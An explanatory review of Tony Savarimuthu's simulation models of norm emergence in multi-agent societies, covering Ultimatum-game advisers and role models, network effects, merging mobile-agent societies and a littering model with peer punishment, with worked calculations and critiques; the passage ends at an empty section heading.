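# Tony Savarimuthu's simulation models of norm emergence in agent societies

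## What a norm is in a simulated society, and when it counts as having emerged

A norm is a behaviour that the members of a society expect of one another, such as tipping in restaurants, exchanging gifts at Christmas or taking one's litter home from the park. Nobody in particular created most of these norms, and since the 1980s some researchers have used computer simulations to study how they arise. In these simulations, a population of simple programs interacts until most or all of them behave alike. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu, a computer scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, has built such simulations since 2007.

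According to the University of Otago, Savarimuthu studied chemical engineering and then software systems at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India, came to Otago in late 2003 and became a professor there in 2023. His work on norms begins in February 2007 with *How Do Norms Emerge in Multi-agent Societies?* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues, 2007), which proposed two ways for a pair of simulated societies to settle on common behaviour. It runs to his doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies* (Savarimuthu, 2011). The first half of the thesis deals with how norms emerge, and the second with how a single agent can work out the norms that already hold around it. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) had taken up the second question the year before.

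Agent-based simulation models a population by modelling its individual members. The programmer writes an agent, a small program that stores a few facts about itself and follows rules for what to do when it meets another agent. The computer makes many copies with different starting values and has them meet over many rounds, while the researcher tallies what they do. In *Simulation and NorMAS*, a 2013 overview, Balke, Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues contrast this with mathematical models that average a population's characteristics. They expect averaging to work less well as the individuals and their interactions become more complex.

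In a toy model, fifty drivers store the word "left" and fifty store "right". Each round, the computer picks two at random and sends them towards each other on a narrow road. They pass if their words match and collide if the words differ. A driver that collides three times in a row changes its word. The rules don't specify a common side of the road. But once chance gives one side a small majority, drivers in the minority collide more often and so change their words more often, and the majority tends to grow until it includes everyone. Which side wins depends on chance in the early rounds, so little can be concluded from a single run.

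### Norms from a designer and norms from interaction

A programmer could prevent the drivers' collisions by programming them all to keep left. Researchers call this off-line design, and it is the simplest form of top-down norm. A milder form leaves the agents some freedom but gives the society an authority. In Harko Verhagen's 2000 doctoral thesis, as Savarimuthu and colleagues summarise it, a top-level entity chooses a fixed norm for the group, and the agents move their own norms towards it.

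Savarimuthu's models are bottom-up because the content of the norm comes from the agents' interactions. They can still include a leader. In one of the two 2007 mechanisms, an advisor announces a norm to the whole group, but it computes that norm from the offers that members have successfully made and accepted.

The practical case for bottom-up norms comes from online virtual worlds like Second Life, where people and programs acting for them move about as animated figures. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, argued that a central monitor could not police such a world effectively, because tracking the huge number of situations agents can be in and actions they can take would require too much computation. They proposed that agents build norms among themselves instead.

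They offered this as a belief and gave no estimate of the computation involved. The argument is also more about who enforces norms than who writes them, because a designer could write a rule against littering and leave the agents to enforce it, which would save the same computation. The openness of these worlds does count against relying on a designer. Savarimuthu observes in the thesis that where agents come and go, norms may emerge that no designer specified, and these cannot be built into newcomers beforehand.

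### Norm, convention and law

In this literature, "norm" can mean a convention, a social norm or a law. Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2011), in a survey of simulation research on norms, distinguished these by what happens when someone violates them. A convention is a behaviour that people share and expect, but nobody punishes violations. It becomes a social norm when peers punish violations, and a law when an institution enforces it.

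Driving on one side of the road can be a convention, a social norm or a law. Among the toy drivers it is a convention, because the harm to a driver on the wrong side comes from the mismatch itself and no other agent chooses to inflict it. If the drivers start to shout at offenders or refuse to let them pass, keeping left becomes a social norm, and with a traffic code, police and fines it becomes a law. On real roads it is all three at once, which fits the remark of Balke and colleagues that the categories are not mutually exclusive and that a behaviour can pass from one to the next, and possibly back.

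Keeping left hardly needs the shouting or the fines, though, because a driver who expects the others to keep left wants to do the same. Savarimuthu and colleagues use a scheme by the sociologist Christine Horne that sorts norms by their effect on the individual and their effect on the society, either of which can be good or bad. Keeping left benefits both. Carrying litter home is slightly inconvenient for the walker and benefits everyone else, so this kind of norm needs members willing to enforce it. A simulated society that settles on a side of the road has therefore solved an easier problem than one that stops littering, even if researchers report both results as norm emergence.

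The definition also requires expectation, because a recurrent pattern of behaviour is not enough to make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing teeth in the morning. Most people do this, but it is a habit rather than a norm because nobody's brushing depends on whether others brush. Many simulations leave out expectation and use "norm" for any behaviour that enough agents share.

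Savarimuthu's papers describe how norms spread between agents using a scheme from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves. In vertical transmission, a parent passes the norm to its offspring; in a simulation, a new agent starts with the behaviour of the agent that produced it. In oblique transmission, a leader passes the norm to followers, and in horizontal transmission, peers pick it up from each other. Balke and colleagues treat vertical and oblique transmission as forms of leadership, since in both a powerful superior convinces the rest. Savarimuthu's simulated societies of 2007 and 2008 have a fixed number of agents and no births, so they don't use vertical transmission. The 2007 models use oblique transmission, in which successful agents advise others, and the 2008 littering model uses horizontal transmission, in which passers-by punish litterers.

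### The Ultimatum game

The toy drivers have only two words to choose from. Agents in the 2007 models have a wider choice because they play the Ultimatum game, which comes from experimental economics. Two anonymous players, A and B, have a sum to divide, say 100 dollars. A proposes a division, and B can only accept or refuse it. If A offers 40 dollars and B accepts, A keeps 60. If B refuses, both get nothing.

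In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. Savarimuthu and colleagues report that when social scientists ran the game with people, proposers in many modern societies offered an even split. Savarimuthu's group chose the game because sociologists cite this result against the economists' view of people as rational and self-interested.

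A norm in this setting is a range of dollar amounts. Each agent has a proposal norm, the range of offers it will make, and an acceptance norm, the range of offers it will accept. An agent that offers between 1 and 30 dollars never closes a deal with partners who accept between 45 and 55, while one that offers between 40 and 50 sometimes does. These two ranges make up the agent's personal norm, which no other agent can see. A society may also have a group norm, a pair of ranges that all its members share.

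Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues wrote in *Role Model Based Mechanism for Norm Emergence in Artificial Agent Societies* (2008, first presented at a workshop in 2007) that their model contains no sanctions, although one could count the money a proposer loses after a refusal as a punishment. If the model has no sanctions, then it produces a convention, as the later survey defines the term.

### Who meets whom

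In most earlier simulations of norms, every agent could meet every other. People deal mainly with co-workers, neighbours and friends, so Savarimuthu and colleagues placed their agents on networks. A link joins two agents that know each other and play together. The average number of links per agent measures how densely connected the society is. The distance between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the diameter is the largest distance in the network.

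Five agents in a row, each linked to the next, have four links among them. Every link has two ends, so the average is 8/5 = 1.6 links per agent, and the diameter is 4. A star, in which four agents are each linked only to a fifth in the middle, has the same number of links and the same average, but its diameter is 2. If a norm travels one link per round, it needs four rounds to get from one end of the row to the other, but at most two to reach everyone in the star.

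In a fully connected network every agent is linked to every other, so each of 200 agents has 199 links and the diameter is 1. In a random network, a model that goes back to the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, each pair of agents is linked with the same probability p. With 20 agents and p = 0.2, an agent has 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 links on average, and with p = 1 the network is fully connected.

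A scale-free network looks quite different, with a few hubs that have very many links and a mass of agents that have only a few. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed how to grow one by adding agents one at a time and letting each newcomer favour partners that already have many links. In the version that Savarimuthu and colleagues give, the probability that a newcomer links to an existing agent v is

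P(v) = (number of links of v) / (|E| + |V|)

where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of agents in the network so far. With 50 agents and 49 links, a hub with ten links attracts the newcomer with probability 10/99, or about 10%, and an agent with one link with probability of about 1%. Many repetitions of this step produce a power law: the share of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−α) for some constant α. If α were 2, agents with ten links would be a hundred times rarer than agents with one.

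### Counting emergence

In these models, a norm has emerged when the share of agents that follow it reaches a threshold chosen by the researcher. Savarimuthu and colleagues set the threshold at 100% in the role-model paper. They note in a footnote that Kittock used 90% in a 1994 study of emergent conventions, and that their own threshold "could very well be 80%". The 2008 littering paper also uses 100% and gives a range of 70% to 100% for other work. In their later survey, Savarimuthu and Cranefield found thresholds from 35% to 100%.

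Suppose that 85 of the 100 toy drivers keep left when the simulation stops. A norm has emerged if the threshold is 70% or 80%, but not if it is Kittock's 90%. Whichever threshold we use, the chance that two drivers who meet at random keep to different sides and collide is 2 × 85 × 15 / (100 × 99), or about 26%. That makes 85% a poor result for a driving norm, but it might be a very good one for a norm against littering in a park, so it seems odd to use the same threshold for both. If the threshold is 100%, one stubborn agent can keep a norm from ever counting as emerged. Few human norms would meet that threshold, and tipping certainly would not.

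According to a footnote in the role-model paper, a norm exists when it is more prevalent than any of its competitors, so in theory any positive share could be enough. This is the rationale for a threshold as low as 35%, but 35% can be the largest share only when there are three or more behaviours. If 60 drivers kept left and 40 kept right, both sides would pass the threshold, and the society would have two norms for the same road.

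Counting the agents that share a norm is harder for offers in the Ultimatum game, since an agent that offers 44 to 52 dollars and one that offers 45 to 53 hold nearly the same norm. In the discussion paper of February 2007, Savarimuthu and colleagues set no percentage and looked at whether the proposal ranges stabilised. Three months later, Savarimuthu and Purvis (2007) reported "100% norm emergence" in *Mechanisms for Norm Emergence in Multi-Agent Societies*, a short conference version of the same work. The two standards differ because ranges can stop moving before they coincide.

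All of these counts measure behaviour, and they can also miss a norm that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of the Ik people by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who found starving hunters going out alone to avoid having to share their prey. Anyone counting shared kills would have found very few, even though the hunters went alone because of the norm of sharing.

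## Leaders and role models as sources of norms

One way to give a simulated society a norm without building it into every agent is to appoint an adviser. In the 1990s Magnus Boman had software agents consult a decision module before they acted, and the module never suggested an action that would break a norm. The top-level entity in Verhagen's thesis advises a whole group in a similar way. In both models the norm never changes, so a researcher can measure how quickly and completely the agents adopt it but already knows which norm it will be. Savarimuthu and colleagues called this norm propagation. To study norm emergence, they needed an adviser whose norm changed with the agents' experience.

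### An adviser that takes feedback

In *Norm Emergence in Multi-agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Cranefield kept the adviser but allowed its norm to change. Two societies with different norms share a territory and play the Ultimatum game for 100 dollars. Agents play only against members of the other society. The initial group norms are as follows.

| Society | Offers it makes | Offers it accepts |
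|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 to 30 dollars | 1 to 100 dollars |
| Benevolent | 55 to 70 dollars | 45 to 55 dollars |

The selfish agents give as little as they can and take whatever they can get. The benevolent agents offer more than half but accept only offers of about half, refusing higher ones as well as lower ones. They would therefore refuse nearly every offer from another benevolent agent, but benevolent agents never play each other.

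Suppose that all agents follow their group norm, that offers spread evenly over each range, and that each side makes the offer in half of the games. A selfish agent offers 30 dollars at most and a benevolent one accepts nothing below 45, so half of all games end with nothing for either player. In the other half, the benevolent agent offers 62.50 dollars on average and keeps 37.50, and the selfish agent always accepts. Over all games the averages are

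selfish society: (0 + 62.50) / 2 = 31.25 dollars

benevolent society: (0 + 37.50) / 2 = 18.75 dollars

If the agents accepted every offer, the two averages would add up to 100 dollars instead of 50. In the first experiment, where neither society changed its norms, the selfish society also earned more, and both societies averaged well below the 50 dollars that each would earn from even splits.

In the second experiment the norms could change. Every agent has a personal norm as well as the group norm. Its autonomy, a number between 0 and 1, determines how often it uses each, so an agent with an autonomy of 0.4 plays four games in ten by its personal norm and six by the group norm. In one iteration, each agent plays everyone in the other society. All agents then tell their society's adviser which offers they successfully made and which they accepted, and the adviser averages these offers and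 shifts the group norm up or down by a fraction. Personal norms change faster, because an agent whose personal norm has led to a set number of refusals in a row moves that norm part of the way towards the group norm, even mid-iteration.

The benevolent society's offers fell and the selfish society's offers rose until about iteration 32. After that, both fluctuated as they drew closer, and they began to converge around iteration 80. Both societies earned more than before. After 100 iterations they still fell short of an even split, which Savarimuthu and colleagues attributed to agents with high autonomy ignoring the group norm. After 5,000 iterations, the outcomes were close to fair.

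Pursuing income alone would not have led the two societies to these apparently fair offers. The selfish agents accept any offer of at least a dollar, and Savarimuthu and colleagues held the acceptance norms constant in the first version of the model, which had 50 agents in each society. A benevolent adviser that cared only about its members' income would therefore have kept lowering their offers towards one dollar. The offers presumably stopped near the middle because the adviser's rule shifts the group norm to accommodate the other society rather than to maximise income.

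Savarimuthu and colleagues based their explanation on the work of the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who held that a norm emerges when people share a goal, know that the norm serves it, know which behaviour brings the norm about, and have an incentive to behave that way. They matched each condition to the model, writing, for instance, that the agents are aware that reporting to the adviser helps the group. But the agents report because they are programmed to, and would do so even if reporting were useless. Opp's conditions describe why people might take part in such a scheme, whereas participation is built into the simulation.

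### Autonomy and the choice of adviser

Savarimuthu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on what slows convergence. In the first, they gave all 20 agents of a single society an autonomy of either 0.2 or 0.8 and measured their success after different numbers of iterations. The society with high autonomy converged more slowly, which nearly follows from the definition of autonomy. If an agent with an autonomy of 0.2 follows advice eight times in ten and one with 0.8 follows it twice in ten, the first gets four times as many chances to change its norm. The result would have been less predictable with a bad adviser, since agents that ignore advice might then do better.

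In the other experiment, 50 agents chose their own advisers, but only from agents whose success rate was higher than theirs by no more than a set "visibility threshold". With a threshold of 5, an agent whose offers succeed 80% of the time can consult agents with success rates between 80% and 85%. Savarimuthu and colleagues tested thresholds of 5, 10, 25 and a top value given as 50 in their text and 40 in their graph, averaging the results over 100 runs. Higher thresholds led to faster convergence. An agent with a 20% success rate can immediately consult an adviser at 45% if the threshold is 25, but with a threshold of 5 it has to work its way up through advisers who are also doing badly.

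### The role-model rule

The adviser in the feedback model serves a whole society. The same 2007 papers also tested a role model, which advises only agents that ask. In Savarimuthu and Purvis's version, the role model is the best performer in each society, and there is no group norm. An agent asks for advice after a number of refusals and may ignore it. The results were almost the same as with collective feedback. In the discussion paper's runs, average offers were 2 to 6% lower in the first iterations, and the difference disappeared in longer runs. Savarimuthu and Purvis remarked that people in real life choose their own role models, and they were already extending the model so that agents could too.

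In the extended model, the agents form a single society connected by a network, and each agent looks for a leader among its neighbours. In each iteration, every agent first plays a fixed number of Ultimatum games with each neighbour. It then sends a request to the neighbour whose offers succeeded most often. For example, if its own offers succeeded 60% of the time and that neighbour's 80%, it asks that neighbour. The neighbour refuses with a probability equal to its autonomy, so an agent with an autonomy of 0.4 refuses four requests in ten. After a refusal, the agent asks the next best neighbour. A neighbour that agrees becomes the agent's only leader and shares its personal norm. Depending on its own autonomy, the follower either ignores this advice or moves its norm part of the way towards the leader's. An agent that finds no leader keeps its norm for that iteration.

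A request for advice changes the asker's norm only if the neighbour agrees to lead and the asker then follows the advice. Suppose every agent has an autonomy of 0.4, and that this is both the probability that it refuses to lead and the probability that it disregards advice. A request to the best neighbour then changes the asker's norm with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If there is a second suitable neighbour to ask, the chance of finding a leader rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the chance of a change rises to 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50. Agents with many links therefore have an advantage in this model, because they can ask someone else if one neighbour refuses. Savarimuthu and colleagues add that a well-connected agent hears of more norms and is likely to come across the best one earlier.

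A parameter sets how far a follower moves. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2008), in *Norm emergence in agent societies formed by dynamically changing networks*, give the example of an agent that offers 40 dollars and has a role model offering 50. It moves to 42, which is one fifth of the gap. If the role model stays at 50 and the agent follows its advice every time, the next offers are 43.6, 44.9 and 45.9. After n moves the offer is

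50 − 10 × 0.8^n

because each move leaves four fifths of the gap. Agents in this society accept offers between 45 and 55 dollars, so the follower gets nothing for its first three improvements and only starts to close deals at the fourth. It keeps going all the same, because the rule looks at the neighbour's success and ignores whether the follower's own last move paid off. An agent that experimented by itself and kept only the changes that brought in money could be stuck at 40 for a long time.

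### How fast a norm spreads on a fixed network

Savarimuthu and colleagues ran the rule on networks of 200 agents with fixed links, averaging 5, 10, 20, 100 or 200 links per agent. (The last figure is rounded up from 199, the number of links each agent has in a fully connected network.) Agents converged faster when they had more links. All agents had converged by the sixth iteration on a random network with 10 links per agent, and by the third on the fully connected network.

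They attribute the slower convergence on the sparser network to path length. A good norm passes from leader to follower along the links, so an agent far from the best performer has to wait until its own leader has learned from someone better. An agent with ten links has up to about a hundred agents two links away, and most of a society of 200 within three. In the fully connected network, every agent can ask the best performer after the first round of games. Convergence still takes three iterations there, so agents on the sparser network probably spend about half of their six iterations gradually shifting their norms and the other half waiting for the good norm to arrive. These runs fit James Kittock's earlier conjecture that a network's diameter is directly related to the rate of convergence.

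The role-model paper doesn't give its settings, but we can also infer something about them from the iteration counts. Offers start between 1 and 100 dollars. An agent that starts at 10 dollars and follows a leader at 50 would need ten moves of one fifth to get above 45, so a run that converges in three iterations must have used a larger step, unless agents move more than once per iteration. Autonomy must also have been low. If it were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the collective feedback model, about a quarter of the agents would disregard advice three times in a row (the average of a³ for a between 0 and 1 is 1/4), and few of those would have started in the accepted range. The figures of three and six iterations therefore apply to a society whose agents usually follow advice, and the comparison between them is more informative than either number alone.

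Random and scale-free networks with the same number of agents and links showed no significant difference in speed. Savarimuthu and colleagues expected this because Albert and Barabási had found that the two kinds of network have similar diameters and average path lengths. They still preferred scale-free networks as a model of society because people know each other through work, church and other groups, and information spreads within these groups. However, such ties are a reason to use a network of tightly knit groups rather than a scale-free network, which has hubs.

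The finding may also depend on the absence of punishment. *Establishing norms with metanorms over interaction topologies* tested a model in which agents punish those who break a norm and those who fail to punish. Norms became established on lattices, where agents are linked in a regular grid, and on small-world networks, which add some shortcuts to such a grid. On scale-free networks, hubs prevented norms from becoming established until the researchers changed the way agents learn. A hub that gives good advice helps the agents around it, but when agents also have to punish each other, the very uneven distribution of links becomes a problem, and networks with similar path lengths may no longer produce similar results.

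### The leadership network

When every agent has picked a leader, the arrows from followers to leaders form a second network on top of the first. Most leaders in it have very few followers and a few have many. Savarimuthu and colleagues plotted the number of leaders with k followers, N(k), relative to the number with exactly one, N(1). On logarithmic axes the points lay roughly along a line with a slope of −1.6, which means

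N(k) / N(1) ≈ k^(−1.6)

For ten followers this gives 0.025, or one such leader for every forty with a single follower.

This inequality is expected on a scale-free network, because an agent can only lead its neighbours and the hubs have the most neighbours. It is more interesting on sparse random networks, which have no real hubs. There it must come largely from the rule itself, because neighbours of a successful agent tend to make the same choice. Anghel and colleagues had already found a similar structure in the minority game, where players win by choosing what most others don't. The agreement between two such different games suggests that imitation of the successful produces this structure fairly generally.

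The exponent is less certain than the pattern. No agent has more than one leader, so among 200 agents there are at most 200 followers, and N(1) can't exceed 200. By the formula, there are then at most five leaders with exactly ten followers, and probably fewer. The lower end of the line is therefore based on only a few agents, and a different curve might fit them equally well.

### The fixed target

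Every agent in the role-model runs accepts offers from 45 to 55 dollars and refuses all others. Savarimuthu and colleagues fixed this range to study proposal norms in isolation, and this choice greatly affects what the experiment can show.

An agent's success in this society is the share of its offers that fall between 45 and 55 dollars. If agents choose evenly among whole-dollar amounts, one that offers 30 to 40 dollars never succeeds, one that offers 40 to 50 succeeds in 6 cases out of 11, and one that offers 44 to 54 succeeds in 10 out of 11. The most successful neighbour is therefore the one whose offers best match the accepted range, and an agent that copies it moves towards that range. By setting the range before the first game, the designer chose where the society would end up. With an accepted range of 20 to 30 dollars, the same rule should have produced a society that offers 20 to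 30, and nobody would have associated the result with fairness.

This makes the model more like Verhagen's than its bottom-up description suggests. The two do differ, because no adviser announces the norm and the agents have to find it by trial and pass it on. But the model again contains a norm that never changes, this time held by the responders. The runs therefore measure how fast a society converges more than how it chooses between rival norms. The toy drivers, by contrast, could have settled on either side of the road. Within the band, chance may still decide between offers of 46 to 48 dollars and offers of 52 to 54, which succeed equally often.

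The fixed target suits a study of speed, because if all runs end in the same place, a difference in the number of iterations must come from the network or from chance. However, "100% norm emergence" in these runs is not evidence that agents can work out a norm of their own. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their first paper and called for work in which both proposal and acceptance norms emerge.

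Later research shows how much depends on the range of offers that responders accept. In the model of *More Than Opinions* (2025), this range develops along with what proposers offer, while the population and its network also change. The sharing norms that emerged ranged from unfair to highly generous. *Emergence of communities and diversity in social networks* (2017) describes an experiment with responders who differed from one another. On fixed networks, the proposers adapted to the responders around them, so the responders in effect led local communities with different norms. No such communities formed when encounters were random. This kind of diversity cannot arise when all responders accept the same range, so full convergence in the role-model runs is weak evidence about societies whose members want different things.

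### Visible success

The rule also assumes that agents know how successful their neighbours are and that an agent's success is due to its norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues defend the first assumption by saying that successful people are easy to recognise in their neighbourhood. This is plausible for wealth or reputation, but less so for what the agents compare, the share of an agent's offers that others have accepted. Even with the visibility threshold, which limits whom an agent may consult, the success rates are always correct.

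The second assumption holds in the model because the designers gave every responder the same accepted range, so only the proposal norm and luck can affect an agent's success rate. It would fail if responders accepted different ranges. For example, an agent that offers 25 dollars to neighbours who accept 20 to 30 would always succeed, but a follower whose other neighbours want at least 45 would fail with them if it copied that offer. Agents would then need a way to tell whether another agent succeeds because of its norm or because its neighbours are easy to satisfy.

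Defining success as acceptance rather than income also matters. Proposers whose offers of 45 and 55 dollars are accepted count as equally good role models, although the first keeps 55 dollars and the second only 45. If agents compared their earnings as proposers, followers would have a reason to lower their offers, and the society might settle on the smallest offer that responders tolerate instead of an even split.

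Besides the lack of sanctions, Savarimuthu and colleagues list other limits of their work. All links count equally, although people give more weight to some advisers than to others. Each experiment covers a single society, on a network where nobody arrives, leaves or makes new acquaintances. The experiments also don't test whether different norms can coexist. The 2008 paper with the 40-dollar example kept the role-model rule and the fixed range of 45 to 55, but let the links change and brought two societies together.

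## Agents that move and meet: merging societies and punishment by peers

People move house, change jobs and lose touch, so the network along which a norm spreads keeps changing. To include this in their simulations, Savarimuthu and colleagues borrowed a model from physics. In *Networks based on collisions among mobile agents*, González, Lind and Herrmann represented people as particles moving in a square box. When two agents collide, they form a link and move off in random directions. An agent's speed rises with its number of links, so a well-linked agent meets more others and gains still more links. Each agent has a limited lifetime, after which its links disappear and a new agent without links replaces it.

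González and colleagues describe the box as a social space, not a physical one, in which agents that are close together have similar tastes and habits. They compared the model with friendship surveys from 84 American schools. Once they had matched the average number of friends, the model also reproduced the spread of friend counts, the tendency of a student's friends to know each other and the number of steps between students. This is good evidence that the networks are realistic, but it doesn't show how norms spread through them.

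Whether a norm can reach everyone depends on the collision rate, which is the average number of collisions that an agent has in its lifetime. If T is the maximum lifetime, an agent lives for T/2 steps on average, and if τ is the average time between its collisions, the rate is

λ = T / (2τ)

An agent that collides every 25 steps has a rate of 2 if T is 100 and 3 if T is 150. In the model the rate rises faster than this, because agents that live longer collect more links and speed up. González and colleagues found that the society consists of many small, unconnected clusters at rates below about 2.04, and that a giant cluster forms at higher rates.

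Savarimuthu and colleagues put 100 agents in a box with sides of 500 units and waited until the average number of links was stable, which takes about twice the maximum lifetime. They recorded the network at each of the next 300 steps, then ran the role-model rule on the recorded networks in order. All agents came to share the norm when the maximum lifetime was 150 steps, but not when it was 50 or 100. They explain that the collision rate exceeded 2.04 only at 150 steps, so a path connected every pair of agents only in that case. Without such a path, an agent can't learn from a successful agent in another cluster.

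The full convergence at 150 is still puzzling. With an average life of 75 steps, a society of 100 agents takes in about 400 newcomers over 300 steps, all of whom start without links. If they also started with random offers, a few agents would always deviate from the norm. Marchant (2017), in *Convention Emergence and Destabilisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a different learning rule on the same kind of network and counted only the largest cluster, because most agents outside it had no links yet. A cluster of 1,000 required about 1,100 agents. Savarimuthu and colleagues must either have left such agents out of the count or given newcomers the norms of the agents they replaced, but they don't state which. Inherited norms would make full convergence much easier to maintain than in a society whose newcomers bring their own habits.

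### Removing the wall

Savarimuthu and colleagues merged two societies by putting two boxes of agents side by side and later removing the wall between them, much as a war or famine might push two populations together. Agents in one box developed a selfish norm of offering 35 to 45 dollars, and agents in the other developed a benevolent norm of offering 55 to 65. All agents started with random offers, so about 70% of those in each box followed neither norm at first.

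With a maximum lifetime of 100, each society settled completely on its own norm before the wall came down. Each norm then held about half of the merged society until around iteration 325, when the selfish norm took over. When Savarimuthu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the norm that took over varied.

In this experiment, unlike the earlier role-model runs, chance can determine which of the rival norms prevails. The researchers don't state which offers the responders accepted. Presumably the accepted range differed between the boxes, since the role-model rule would otherwise have led both societies to the same norm. The selfish norm has no built-in advantage after the merger, because agents choose role models by their accepted offers, not their income.

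The graph of the merger shows a single run, so convergence at iteration 325 may not be typical. The repeated runs show that either norm can win, but Savarimuthu and colleagues don't report how often each did, so we can't tell whether the contest is even or the selfish norm wins nine times in ten. Even if each norm had won five of ten runs, the selfish norm's true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

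Later work on the same kind of network makes it plausible that competing norms have equal chances of winning. Marchant, Griffiths and Leeke (2015), in *Convention Emergence and Influence in Dynamic Topologies*, gave agents ten equally good actions, and each became the convention in about a tenth of the runs. Their agents learned from their own payoffs instead of copying role models, so the comparison is rough. Small interventions could also decide which action won. In Marchant's thesis, ten well-placed agents that never changed their action led a society of about a thousand to adopt that action in nearly every run.

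With a maximum lifetime of 50, about 70% of one society followed the selfish norm and about 90% of the other followed the benevolent norm when the wall came down. Afterwards the two norms coexisted at similar levels, and some agents followed neither. Savarimuthu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of links between the societies, so the result is a poor model of communities that deal with each other daily and still keep their own customs. Marchant's results, from 30 runs per setting, support the idea that lifetime matters. When lifetimes were short relative to the time between collisions, up to 60% of the runs at a setting failed to converge within 10,000 steps. With longer lifetimes, every run converged, typically around step 500.

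But lifetime can't be the whole explanation. At a lifetime of 100, the single society in the first experiment fell short of full convergence, while both societies in the merger experiment reached it. Crowding may explain the difference, because agents in a denser box collide more often. Savarimuthu and colleagues don't report the density of the two equal boxes, so we can't check this.

They did vary density in another merger, between 25 selfish agents and 75 benevolent ones. The small society had 0.0004 agents per unit of area and the large one 0.000048, which corresponds to boxes with sides of 250 and 1,250 units. The aim was to make the small society tight-knit and the large one loose. The results again depended on the maximum lifetime:

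| Maximum lifetime | After the wall came down |
|---|---|
| 50 | No convergence; most agents kept random norms |
| 100 | Benevolent norm ahead, but not universal |
| 200 | Convergence on the benevolent norm |

Savarimuthu and colleagues attribute the result at 200 to the undecided agents, who were more numerous in the larger society and adopted one of the two norms after the merger. The small society lost its norm despite its tighter network, but it was also outnumbered three to one. The researchers wanted to find out when a small, tight-knit society can spread its norm to a larger one. Since size and density changed together, we can't tell from the experiment how much a tight network helps. Merging two equally large societies with different densities would be more informative.

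### Litter in a park

The littering model is the first described so far in which agents punish each other. Savarimuthu and colleagues published it in 2008 in two versions with the same title, a short conference paper and a longer one. Agents again move about in a square, which now represents a park, and when two collide, each sees whether the other litters. The collisions create no links, and each iteration pairs two of the 100 agents at random, so the movement seems mainly a way to picture the encounters.

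Half of the agents start as litterers. In each meeting, an agent gains 0.5 points if it litters and loses 0.5 if it doesn't, whatever the other agent does. Some of the non-litterers are punishers, who lose points each time they punish a litterer. Each litterer has an autonomy between 0 and 9, which sets how many punishments it takes to make it stop. Under the published rules, punishment takes no points from the litterer. Every agent starts with 100 points and switches its behaviour if its total falls below a survival score of 50, so a punisher that runs low on points becomes a litterer.

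The versions differ in how litter harms the society. In the short paper, every agent loses 1/100 of a point for each agent that litters. In the longer version, the park has a condition between 0 (unusable) and 1 (clean), which drops by 0.01 for every ten acts of littering. An agent's payoff is its own 0.5 or −0.5 plus the park's condition.

In the first experiment, punishing costs 0.01 points and the share of punishers varies. The percentages appear to refer to the whole society, so 10% means ten agents. In the second, 25% of agents are punishers and the cost varies. The table shows which behaviour won.

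| Setting | Short paper | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% punishers | not tested | littering |
| 10% punishers | littering | not littering |
| 25% punishers | not littering | not littering |
| 50% punishers | not littering | not tested |
| Cost of 0.1 | not littering | not littering |
| Cost of 1 | littering | not littering |
| Cost of 10 | littering | littering |

### Why the two versions disagree

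The likely reason for the two reversals is the payoff for not littering. In a clean park, a non-litterer loses 0.5 points per meeting under the short paper's rules but gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points under the longer version's. Agents switch behaviour after enough punishments or when their score falls below 50, so the outcome depends on whether non-litterers can avoid switching until the litterers have changed. If agents instead compared the two behaviours, this difference in payoff would not matter, because littering earns exactly one point more in both versions.

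Under the short paper's rules, a non-litterer has 50 points to lose and loses 0.5 at each meeting, so it lasts at most 100 meetings. With ten punishers, a litterer meets one in about every tenth meeting, so litterers that need nine punishments, the most any need, stop only after about 90 meetings. Other agents' litter also lowers the non-litterers' scores. If each litterer takes 0.01 points from them per meeting, they last only about 60 meetings, and by then roughly a third of the litterers are still littering. With 25 punishers, all the litterers stop within about 36 meetings, well before the non-litterers run out of points. In the longer version, non-litterers don't lose points while the park's condition is 0.5 or better, so fewer punishers can be enough.

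Savarimuthu and colleagues say larger groups of punishers succeed because their members share the points lost through punishing. Each punishment takes only 0.01 points from the punisher, so this can hardly matter. Even a punisher that met only litterers for 100 meetings would lose just one point by punishing them.

The number of points a punisher loses per punishment does matter in the second experiment. Litterers need 4.5 punishments on average, so converting all 50 takes 225 punishments, or nine for each of the 25 punishers. At 10 points per punishment, each punisher would lose 90 points, more than it can lose, and littering wins in both versions. At 1 point, each would lose nine, well within what punishers in the longer version can lose. In the short paper, they have already lost about 27 points by the time the most stubborn litterers stop (18 for not littering and 9 for other agents'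 litter). Losing another nine leaves less room for bad luck, and every punisher that gives up makes success less likely for the others. Chance does seem to matter near this point, since Savarimuthu and colleagues found that the winner differed between runs at 0.5 points per punishment.

These calculations use the published rules, but the programs may have worked differently, and the longer version's almost certainly did. By the published rules, with ten punishers, the litterers would litter more than 2,000 times before they all stopped, and 1,000 times is enough to take the park from clean to unusable. Yet the graph shows the park returning to a condition of 1, and Savarimuthu and colleagues give no rule for how it recovers. They also write that agents stop littering when the park's condition falls below 0.5, but in their results a park in bad condition leads everyone to litter.

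The short paper's rules have a similar problem. Even if every agent stopped littering, each would still lose 0.5 points per meeting and fall below 50 within about 5,000 iterations. By the stated rules, a norm against littering could emerge but not last, although Savarimuthu and colleagues ran the simulation for up to 18,000 iterations.

### News about the park

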